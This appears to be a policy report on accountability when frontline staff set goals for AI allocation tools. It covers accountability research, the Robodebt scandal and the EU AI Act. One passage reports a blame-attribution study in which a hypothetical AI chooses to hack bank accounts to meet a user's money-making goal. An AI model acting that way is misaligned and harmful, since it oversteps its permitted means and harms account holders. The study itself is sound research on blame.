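Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded from a review of the research that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or amplify it. Accountability works best when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. They should also not know the audience's own opinion, because people who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it. *Do the Right Thing*,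 an experiment with staff of several advertising agencies, found that accountability could lead people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) cites studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

In laboratory studies, process accountability has mostly worked better than outcome accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that it leads people to search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and be less likely to continue with a failing choice just because they have already invested in it. One explanation is that demanding good results puts people under more stress without giving them guidance on how to achieve those results.

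But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to organisations. Laboratory participants usually don't know which procedures their evaluators prefer, so they think broadly to prepare for any question. Employees usually know, and can satisfy an evaluator by following the approved steps even if the steps are poor. English social workers did something similar when they completed the parts of the assessment form that mattered for their deadlines. Many experiments also treated the two groups differently. People accountable for their process could expect an interview about their thinking, while some of those accountable for outcomes got only a bonus for good results. The apparent benefit of process accountability may partly come from being treated with respect.

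De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* that process accountability improved judgement in simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately, but not in tasks where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Decisions about families are often of the second kind, since a move between relatives' homes may signal danger in one family and good support in another.

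*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test, which took place outside the laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers in a ten-month forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mix of both. The volunteers gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

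The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for each possible answer. If a forecaster gives an event a 75 percent chance and it happens, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

The pooled forecasts scored 0.330 under process accountability, 0.297 under the mix and 0.277 under outcome accountability, where lower scores are better. For questions with two possible answers, the gap between process and outcome accountability is roughly the difference between always giving the correct answer a 59 percent chance and always giving it 63 percent. This gap grew over time.

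Forecasters under process accountability, who had to defend their reasoning, wrote explanations that were more useful to other forecasters. The mixed group shared knowledge better than the outcome group and forecast more accurately than the process group.

The process score in this experiment was imperfect. Half of it came from measures such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations, and the other half came from other forecasters' ratings. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a different version of process accountability might have done better. The tournament also suited outcome accountability unusually well, because every question had a clear answer and participants received accuracy scores about three times a month, whereas few caseworkers get feedback that quick or clear.

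### When staff feel less accountable

An official may have a formal duty to explain a decision but not expect anyone to ask. Researchers therefore study felt accountability, which includes whether people expect to have to explain their decisions and whether they regard the person or body they answer to as legitimate and expert.

AI assistance may weaken officials' felt accountability. In an experiment reported in *Reduced perceived discretion, diminished felt accountability, and ineffective gender representation* (Xiao, 2026), 399 respondents read short descriptions of frontline work that varied two factors, one of which was AI assistance. AI assistance reduced felt accountability, especially the expectation of having to give an account. An important reason was that respondents felt they had less discretion. Gender representation, the idea that officials can serve clients of their own gender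 better, unexpectedly made the decline worse. In a survey experiment with 190 traffic police, AI use also reduced felt accountability by reducing perceived discretion.

In another experiment, reported in *Artificial intelligence, types of decisions, and street-level bureaucrats*, Wang, Xie and Li (2024) found that AI reduced perceived discretion but made people more willing to implement a decision. If both findings hold in practice, staff could become more willing to carry out decisions they feel less responsible for. However, vignettes measure how people think they would feel about an invented case. They cannot show whether the feeling lasts after months of using a system, or whether it changes how carefully staff read files.

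A preference prompt would give workers more discretion, so by the same reasoning it might make them feel more accountable, but experiments on cheating suggest the opposite. In *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal than when they had to tell the machine exactly what to do. More than 80 percent of those who set a goal cheated, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

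Caseworkers do not usually earn money from a ranking, so this figure does not predict how many would misuse a prompt. But a general goal may let people get a result they would be uncomfortable requesting outright. For example, "Give priority to families whose cases we can close quickly" is easier to type than "make families with complicated problems wait".

### Whom other people blame

Citizens' reactions matter because elected politicians and managers often respond to public blame. If people blame the software, officials may face fewer questions.

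The evidence is mixed on whether people blame public bodies less when AI is involved in a decision. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. Participants blamed the government less when AI had made or assisted the decision. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination. Respondents held public bodies no less responsible when an algorithm was the cause. But they assigned more responsibility when the algorithm was built in-house than when an outside company had built it, so outsourcing could protect an agency from some of the blame.

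In the United States, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether judges could avoid blame by following an algorithm or would attract more blame by departing from it. They found no support for either effect in three representative samples. The studies differ in country, type of failure and type of official, so they do not show which difference matters most. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that whether humans or machines are blamed more depends on the comparison. It also distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility.

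Following an AI's advice seems to be a slightly weaker excuse than following a person's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers held advisers partly responsible when someone followed their advice, giving human advisers responsibility scores of about 37.5 and AI advisers about 35. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much in an inquiry.

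The experiment most relevant to preference prompts varied how much the user had decided. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that made money by hacking bank accounts. British and American participants rated how much they blamed the user and the AI, each from 0 to 100.

| What the user and the AI decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
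|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed a user who chose only the goal no more than one who chose neither the goal nor the method. When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause and saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause.

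A caseworker who types a goal and lets a language model choose the weights is in much the same position as the user in the middle row. If the public reacts as the participants did, it would put most of the blame on the software, which cannot face consequences. The comparison is imperfect, because hacking is a crime that the user never mentioned, whereas moving other families down the list follows directly from asking for some to come first. The participants also knew exactly who had decided what, whereas a real forum would have to work that out from records.

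Being blamed for a decision is also different from having to explain it. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Chinese citizens who should account for an AI-assisted welfare decision. Respondents considered humans more legitimate than AI systems in this role, and preferred the officials who operated the system to its developers. People may therefore blame the software and still want the caseworker to answer their questions.

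### What a worker who sets a goal should answer for

None of these experiments tested a frontline worker who writes a goal for an allocation system, but they help in choosing what such a worker should answer for. Outcome accountability had the best result in a long experiment, and it leaves staff free to find better methods. But in this setting, the results come late and depend heavily on luck.

Suppose the town judges goals by whether the families who get a place are still in their homes a year later, and that 70 percent are under one goal and 60 percent under another. With two places a month, each goal would cover 24 families in a year, and the town would need a second year to see how the last of them fared. Even then, the worse goal would match or beat the better one about 28 percent of the time by chance. A caseworker judged on those figures would learn little from them, and would have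 a reason to favour families who were likely to keep their homes anyway.

The caseworker should therefore answer mainly for the process, before the goal takes effect. The research suggests that they should talk to someone who knows the work and has not revealed which families they would favour. This reviewer could ask what evidence supports the goal, which families would lose a place and what the caseworker found in those families' files. Varying the questions between reviews would make it harder to rely on a stock answer. The questions should also be respectful, since Patil and colleagues warn that people react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent.

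Someone still has to answer for the outcomes, or a well-argued goal could go on harming families indefinitely. The programme's managers are best placed to do this, because they can combine results from many goals over several years and have the authority to withdraw a goal that isn't working. The caseworker can fairly answer straight away for only one result, which is who gained and who lost a place on the day the goal changed.

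## Robodebt in Australia: what happened to staff warnings and who was held to account

Frontline staff are often the first to notice when a goal is causing harm, and managers can answer for the results only if they learn of it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff and government lawyers repeatedly warned their superiors, yet the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019.

Robodebt was an automated system for claiming money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Ministers and senior officials set its goal of saving money, and some of the staff who had to carry it out objected. Unlike a caseworker who changes a ranking with a prompt, these staff did not choose the system's goal, so the case is about how staff raise concerns with the people above them rather than how to control staff.

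### How averaging created false debts

Under Australian law, benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. If the total did not match what the person had declared, they received a letter asking them to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the total, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights and claimed back any benefit they would not have been entitled to on that average income.

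Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman claims the benefit for 13 fortnights while she has no work, then stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

| | What happened | What the system assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
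| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but the system generates a debt of A$5,850 plus a 10 percent penalty. According to Austaxpolicy, students were especially exposed to this error because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

The Department of Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to look at a file. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, describes how the scheme removed most of this work. The department planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly online. It deliberately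 left the compliance division's phone number off its letters to recipients. Some people needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

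The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The next government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 (Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Some people with alleged debts died by suicide. After such deaths, the department reviewed individual cases but not the scheme itself.

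### The lawyers' warning

Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme, while a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services also found in its own analysis that year that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand.

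The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* describes what happened to the legal warning. In January 2015 an official at Social Services strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, against the proposal. Wilson told the head of her department, and Social Services sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He removed every reference to averaging and to new legislation from the next draft of the briefing for ministers.

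The final briefing to Scott Morrison, then social services minister, stated that the scheme would need new legislation but did not make the reason obvious. A few weeks later, the Cabinet paper said that no legislation was needed and that the department would assess income as before. Cabinet approved the scheme without seeing the warning. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison had failed to ask why the legal position had changed and had therefore allowed Cabinet to be misled.

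### What frontline staff reported

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, saw that the new process did not gather enough information to establish whether someone owed a debt. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then her assistant director and director.

In January 2017, amid widespread press reports of false debts, Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, emailed all staff to say that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor wrote back to warn her that "you are being misled", The Canberra Times reported. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's warning.

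Taylor was not the only employee with concerns. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, testified that there was "no rationale" for how the debts came up. Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that when staff raised concerns, they heard "over and over" that the system was working as intended. In Bannister's *‘So sad, too bad’ response to robodebt impacts*, a social worker recalled senior employees responding "so sad, too bad". *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions in which others said they had known that the debt recovery was illegal and feared repercussions for speaking up. These later recollections are weaker evidence than Taylor's emails, which show what she told her superiors at the time.

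### Legal advice that nobody finished

In January 2017, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging because the department had not obtained its own. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had the work stopped because she was concerned that an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman might expose the scheme as unlawful. In 2018, her successor, Renée Leon, asked the department's chief lawyer whether it had made an error. The chief lawyer said no, even though the department's analysis had found no convincing argument for averaging.

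At Social Services, an official who had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017 asked to seek outside legal advice, but her superiors refused. A more senior colleague ordered the advice in July 2018. In August, the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft concluding that the law did not permit the department to work out entitlements by averaging income. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

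### How the outside checks failed

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began examining the scheme in early 2017. Social Services supplied new legal advice that supported averaging "as a last resort" and withheld the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman's office then found a reference to new legislation in a Human Services document and asked again. Social Services handed over the 2014 advice but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the concerns raised in it.

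The Ombudsman accepted this and reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then used the report to answer critics, which protected the scheme.

Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, correctly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each case, but it did not appeal the rulings or stop using averaging elsewhere. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

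Two people took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, who concluded in September 2019 that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. In November, almost five years after the first legal warning, the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. It settled the second case with a court declaration that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

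### Consequences for officials and ministers

The Royal Commission began in August 2022, after a change of government. It had the time and powers to trace individual contributions despite the problem of many hands. It heard 115 witnesses, obtained more than 958,000 documents, and referred some individuals to other bodies for investigation.

The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Wong (2024) reports in *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music* that the commission named only the two former heads of Human Services. According to The New Daily (2024), Campbell's breaches included failing to seek legal advice and causing averaging to resume in August 2017 after a partial pause.

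The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. The Inspector, the commission's official watchdog, examined that refusal and found in the *Inspector’s Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission’s decision not to investigate referrals* (2024) that the main issue was what the commissioner did after declaring a conflict of interest. An investigation began in April 2025 and reported in March 2026.

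| Person | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services officials in 2015 | Retired, not referred for prosecution |
| Serena Wilson | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 | Retired, not referred for prosecution |
| Kathryn Campbell | 12 breaches of the code of conduct | Publicly named, cleared of corrupt conduct |
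| Renée Leon | 13 breaches of the code of conduct | Publicly named |
| Scott Morrison | Allowed Cabinet to be misled, according to the Royal Commission | Cleared of corrupt conduct |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains why the Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Both made important admissions during the investigation, but the law did not allow a criminal court to use them. Without those admissions, a jury could reasonably have doubted what each had intended. An inquiry that can compel people to talk may therefore learn more than a criminal court but make punishment less likely.

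The two inquiries also disagreed about Withnell. The Royal Commission concluded that he had meant to mislead Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had deliberately misled colleagues in Social Services. It did not find that he had meant to mislead Cabinet, because by the time the Cabinet paper was ready, others might have persuaded him that no legislation was necessary.

The state paid much more than any official did. In 2020 it settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts (The New Daily, 2023). In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. This compensation comes from taxpayers and does not identify who should have acted on Taylor's warning.

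It is also unclear how widely officials learned from the scandal. ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform* found that a quarter of federal public servants heard nothing about it from their agency head in the six months after the Royal Commission's report. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that another automated system had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments 964 times between April 2022 and July 2024, as reported in Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025).

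A similar failure in the Dutch childcare benefits affair led to a stronger political response than Australia's. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, but this held ministers accountable as a group, and the same prime minister led the next government. In both countries, the response came too late to protect the people the lawyers had been worried about.

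### What the people affected could find out

Robodebt's letters did not explain how the department had calculated a debt. Someone who suspected a mistake had to work out the method, find old payslips and appeal, without access to the tribunal's decisions in similar cases.

Publishing information about a system does not necessarily solve this problem. Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort some visitor visa applications by risk, and has published an impact assessment, based on a standard questionnaire, and an outside review of the system. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Applicants could learn that the system existed and what safeguards the department described, but they still could not understand the decisions in their own cases. They compared experiences with strangers and guessed at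 the criteria. The impact assessment also failed to capture what long waits and uncertainty meant for them. People who post on Reddit may be more frustrated than other applicants, but the documents would not explain individual cases any better to anyone else.

Even people who know what to challenge often meet resistance. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI systems and identified six ways in which organisations respond:

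- denying responsibility
- denying or playing down the harm
- restricting people's ability to complain
- defending the algorithm
- avoiding scrutiny
- making limited concessions or delaying

Human Services did several of these things. It defended averaging as a last resort and conceded individual cases while keeping the scheme. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes, so their study cannot show how common each response is. They found that successes were often partial or reversible, and they advise challengers to keep up the pressure after an organisation promises to change. The partial pause in averaging in 2017, which ended after about six months, supports that advice.

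### What an escalation rule needs

An escalation rule for staff who think a system is doing harm could name a recipient for warnings, require a reply, give someone the power to stop the system, and provide a route outside the line of command. Australia had no rule that did all four, so Robodebt can show only what was missing when warnings failed. Successful warnings also rarely lead to a royal commission, so these cases do not show how often ordinary channels work.

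The evidence for sending warnings to a **named recipient** is the weakest. Taylor told specific people at several levels, including the head of the department, and the scheme continued. Naming a recipient does help afterwards, because it leaves a record of who knew. The recipient should not be someone who approved the system, because acting on the warning would mean admitting a mistake.

A **duty to reply** has better support. It might have forced someone to deal with the Clayton Utz draft, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. But staff and the Ombudsman did get replies, so a useful duty would also require the recipient to address the specific concern and give evidence. Someone else should check the answer, because the Australian Public Service Commission found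 that when officials sought assurances, "too few followed up" to see whether those assurances held true in practice.

The Robodebt case most strongly supports giving someone the **power to stop the system**. The tribunal could cancel a debt, much as a supervisor can reverse a decision on one family, but it could not end the use of averaging. The Ombudsman could only investigate and recommend. The scheme stopped when the government faced a court case it expected to lose. Ministers and department heads could have stopped it at any time, so the power also has to belong to someone who does not depend on the system's success.

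The cases also support an **outside route** for warnings, provided the outsider can get the facts independently. The Dutch memo and most of the Australian warnings stayed with people who had reasons to ignore them. The Ombudsman was independent but relied on documents and explanations chosen by the departments it was investigating. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended legally requiring officials to assist the Ombudsman and giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information. It also proposed publishing the rules behind automated decisions and creating a body to audit those decisions.

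In the town with six families, a housing officer might notice that people close to eviction have stopped getting places since the caseworker's prompt took effect. The officer should be able to report this to a named auditor who did not approve the prompt, can open the change log directly and has a few days to answer. If the concern looks serious, the auditor could restore the previous objective for new decisions while the town investigates. This would be easier than suspending the whole programme, but families like D and F would then miss out on places, so the auditor should have to give reasons for a pause and set a date for ending or renewing it.

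## The EU AI Act: who is responsible when staff change a system's goal

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility in advance between two kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses the system under its own authority. This division comes from product-safety law, in which a manufacturer sells a finished product and is responsible for its design. It works less well when the deployer's staff can change what the system does by typing a sentence.

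Suppose a benefits office in an EU country buys a tool from a software company to rank applications for a heating grant. The tool scores each household's need from its income, health and housing, and the office pays grants from the top of the list until the money runs out. A caseworker then types "put older claimants first", and a 34-year-old woman with a lung condition no longer ranks high enough to get a grant.

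### Whether the tool is high-risk

Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by use. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that this is one of four uses listed under essential services. A system that lists poor households for a heating grant almost certainly counts, because the list determines who gets paid. A tool that only chose which file staff opened first would be harder to classify if everyone eligible would eventually be paid.

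The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives the example of a system that does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. The company might claim this exception because its tool only sorts the list and a caseworker decides. But the office pays grants in list order, so the sorting affects when people are paid. The exception also never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate matters such as their finances or health.

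The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a chapter on public benefits. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect a system's classification under the draft. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that even the final guidelines will not be binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

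### What the company and the office owe

The company is the provider and the office is the deployer. The caseworker is neither, because they use the tool under the office's authority. An office that built its own tool would be both provider and deployer.

| Duty | Company (provider) | Office (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the tool to record events automatically, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months (Articles 12 and 19) | Keep any logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
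| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so (Article 26) |
| Rights impact assessment | None | Assess who could suffer harm, and how, before first use (Article 27) |
| Explanation | Supply instructions that help the office interpret the results (Article 13) | Explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision to a person who asks (Article 86) |

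Article 12 requires logs that help to identify situations that may lead to a "substantial modification" of the system. A typed instruction could be such a situation, so there is a good argument that a benefits tool has to record it. The article does not specify what else the log must contain, such as the resulting weights or the people affected. Six months is a short time to keep these logs, because a claimant who appeals after a year could find the record gone unless the office keeps it for as long as people can appeal.

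The oversight rules do not require a second person to approve the caseworker's instruction. Article 14 requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. For benefits systems, the company itself carries out the conformity assessment (the formal check against the Act's requirements), so no outsider has to examine the tool before it goes on sale.

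The rights impact assessment must describe the groups the system could affect, the likely harms, the oversight arrangements and how people can complain. The office must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and update the assessment when its contents go out of date. An instruction that moves younger claimants down the list changes who is at risk. But rewriting the assessment for every new instruction would be impractical, so the office would do better to assess the main kinds of instruction beforehand.

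The 34-year-old woman can ask the office for an explanation if she believes that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. An honest answer has to mention the instruction, since it was a main element of the decision. But she may not know to ask, because the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the office to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but not that somebody has changed its goal.

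### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Few of these duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date |
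| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay was mainly due to late technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

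If the office starts using the tool before December 2027, it may have until August 2030 to comply. A significant change to the tool's design would end that grace period early. Adding a box for typed instructions to an older tool would probably be such a change.

The Omnibus amendment left Articles 12, 14, 19, 26 and 86 and Annex III unchanged. Under the revised Article 27, the office can reuse parts of its data-protection impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office will supply a template. Article 25, on who becomes a provider, now specifies in more detail how the original provider must help a new one. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now requires them only to "take measures to support" staff learning. Article 26 still has the stricter requirement that overseers be competent.

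The right to an explanation in Article 86 may already apply. The postponement names only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right began on 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is in the postponed part, so the right arguably has no effect until that rule applies. Both readings are plausible. An office that explains its decisions now avoids the risk of relying on the wrong one.

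### Whether a typed instruction makes the office a provider

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. The office would then have to carry out a conformity assessment, write technical documentation and run a risk-management system. The company would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to hand over documentation, disclose known faults and give the office access for testing. The Omnibus made it possible to fine a company that refuses to do so.

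A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment. It must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose that the provider assessed.

The caseworker's sentence could meet both parts of this definition. The company tested the tool for accuracy and bias when it ranked households by need, and those results no longer describe what it does. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank on regulation, suggests that official guidance should include the question of whether a change significantly affects matters such as bias. The Act defines a system's purpose by what the provider specified in its instructions and documentation. If those describe ranking by need, ranking by age is arguably a different purpose.

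The opposing argument is that the tool still ranks applications for the same grant, and a caseworker who types in the box the company built for instructions is simply using the product. If every sentence counted as a modification, the office would need a new conformity assessment each time, and the company, which understands the software best, would lose its duties as provider. CERRE warns against a reading so broad that organisations become afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or advised on its series of papers, and they would benefit from a narrow reading, but the practical objection is sound.

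CERRE's closest example is a retailer that buys a high-risk tool to rank job applicants. The retailer's personnel department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides. This may change the risks even though nobody has touched the code or the training data. CERRE leaves open who is then responsible and asks the Commission to settle the question.

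Until the Commission or a court settles this, the outcome probably depends on what the company assessed. An instruction within a range that the company tested is ordinary use. A standing instruction that the company never considered, and that changes who gets a grant, fits the definition of a substantial modification quite well. CERRE also proposes periodic checks on whether a series of small changes has become substantial.

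Even if the office remains a deployer, Article 26 requires it to use the tool according to the company's instructions. If those instructions rule out ranking by age, the office is in breach for failing to prevent it, whoever counts as the provider.

The risk is greater if the caseworker pastes the applications into a general office chatbot and asks it to rank them. No company has assessed that chatbot for benefits decisions, and the office may have made it a high-risk system by using it for such a decision. CERRE is unsure how far this rule applies when staff use a general assistant for supporting work, such as summarising CVs, but ranking people for a grant is much closer to the decision.

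The change of provider could also go unnoticed. CERRE finds that an organisation that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider. The company might still believe it is responsible, and the office might not know that responsibility has passed to it.

### How a provider could permit instructions in advance

Because the definition excludes changes that the provider planned, the company can decide beforehand which instructions staff may give. There is an explicit rule of this kind for systems that continue to learn after sale. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it, the change is not a substantial modification. For typed instructions, the company would have to rely on the general definition, but it could follow the same method:

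1. Choose the criteria that staff may adjust, and by how much.
2. Test accuracy and bias across the whole range.
3. Put the range and the results in the technical documentation.
4. Enforce the range in ordinary code.

The test can be exhaustive for a simple scoring formula. Suppose the supplier of the system used by the town with six families lets staff make housing risk count between 1.5 and 3 times as much as children's needs. Family B gets a place at every setting in that range. The other place goes to A if housing counts more than 1.75 times as much, and to D if it counts less. The town can debate that single trade-off before staff enter anything into the system. If new families applied every month, the supplier would have to run the test on a large set of past cases instead, and could still miss an unusual one.

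CERRE points out that providers have a strategic choice in how broadly they define the assessment. A broader definition leaves the provider, rather than the office, responsible for more of what staff do. A text box that accepts any instruction is hard to defend, because the provider cannot test every instruction but must still plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as someone typing an instruction about age.

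### Automated decisions and ranking by age

Data-protection law already applies to the office. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for instance where national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Organisations often assumed that the rule did not cover them if a person signed off on the decision at the end.

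The Court of Justice made that assumption much riskier in a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny making a decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

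If staff at the benefits office pay grants in list order, the ranking is probably the decision in the same sense. The office might answer that a human chose the goal, but the caseworker chose a rule without considering the woman of 34, so it is hard to see how that choice counts as human involvement in her case.

In February 2025 the Court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It suggested that the explanation could show how different personal data would have changed the result. The woman might then learn that she would have received the grant at 70, but she would still not know that a caseworker had introduced the criterion that morning.

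Equality law only partly limits the instruction. The EU directive against age discrimination covers employment and excludes payments from state social security schemes. A 2008 proposal to extend protection beyond work has been stuck for years. National constitutions and equality laws often go further, but they typically allow different treatment by age if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Protecting people from cold is a legitimate aim, but using age as a stand-in for vulnerability is harder to justify when the tool already holds health data, and the woman's lung condition shows why. In many countries, a caseworker also has no power to add a condition to a benefit that parliament created.

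Other characteristics have stronger protection. The EU's race equality directive does cover social protection. If ethnic minorities in the area are younger on average, an age rule could indirectly disadvantage them, and the office would have to justify it. The Omnibus makes this easier to check by letting deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias, but it does not require them to check.

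### Whether human oversight can work

Article 14 relies on people to notice when a system goes wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies of this general kind and argued that people oversee algorithms poorly, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often cannot tell the two apart. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the frontline worker. Green would instead require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public review.

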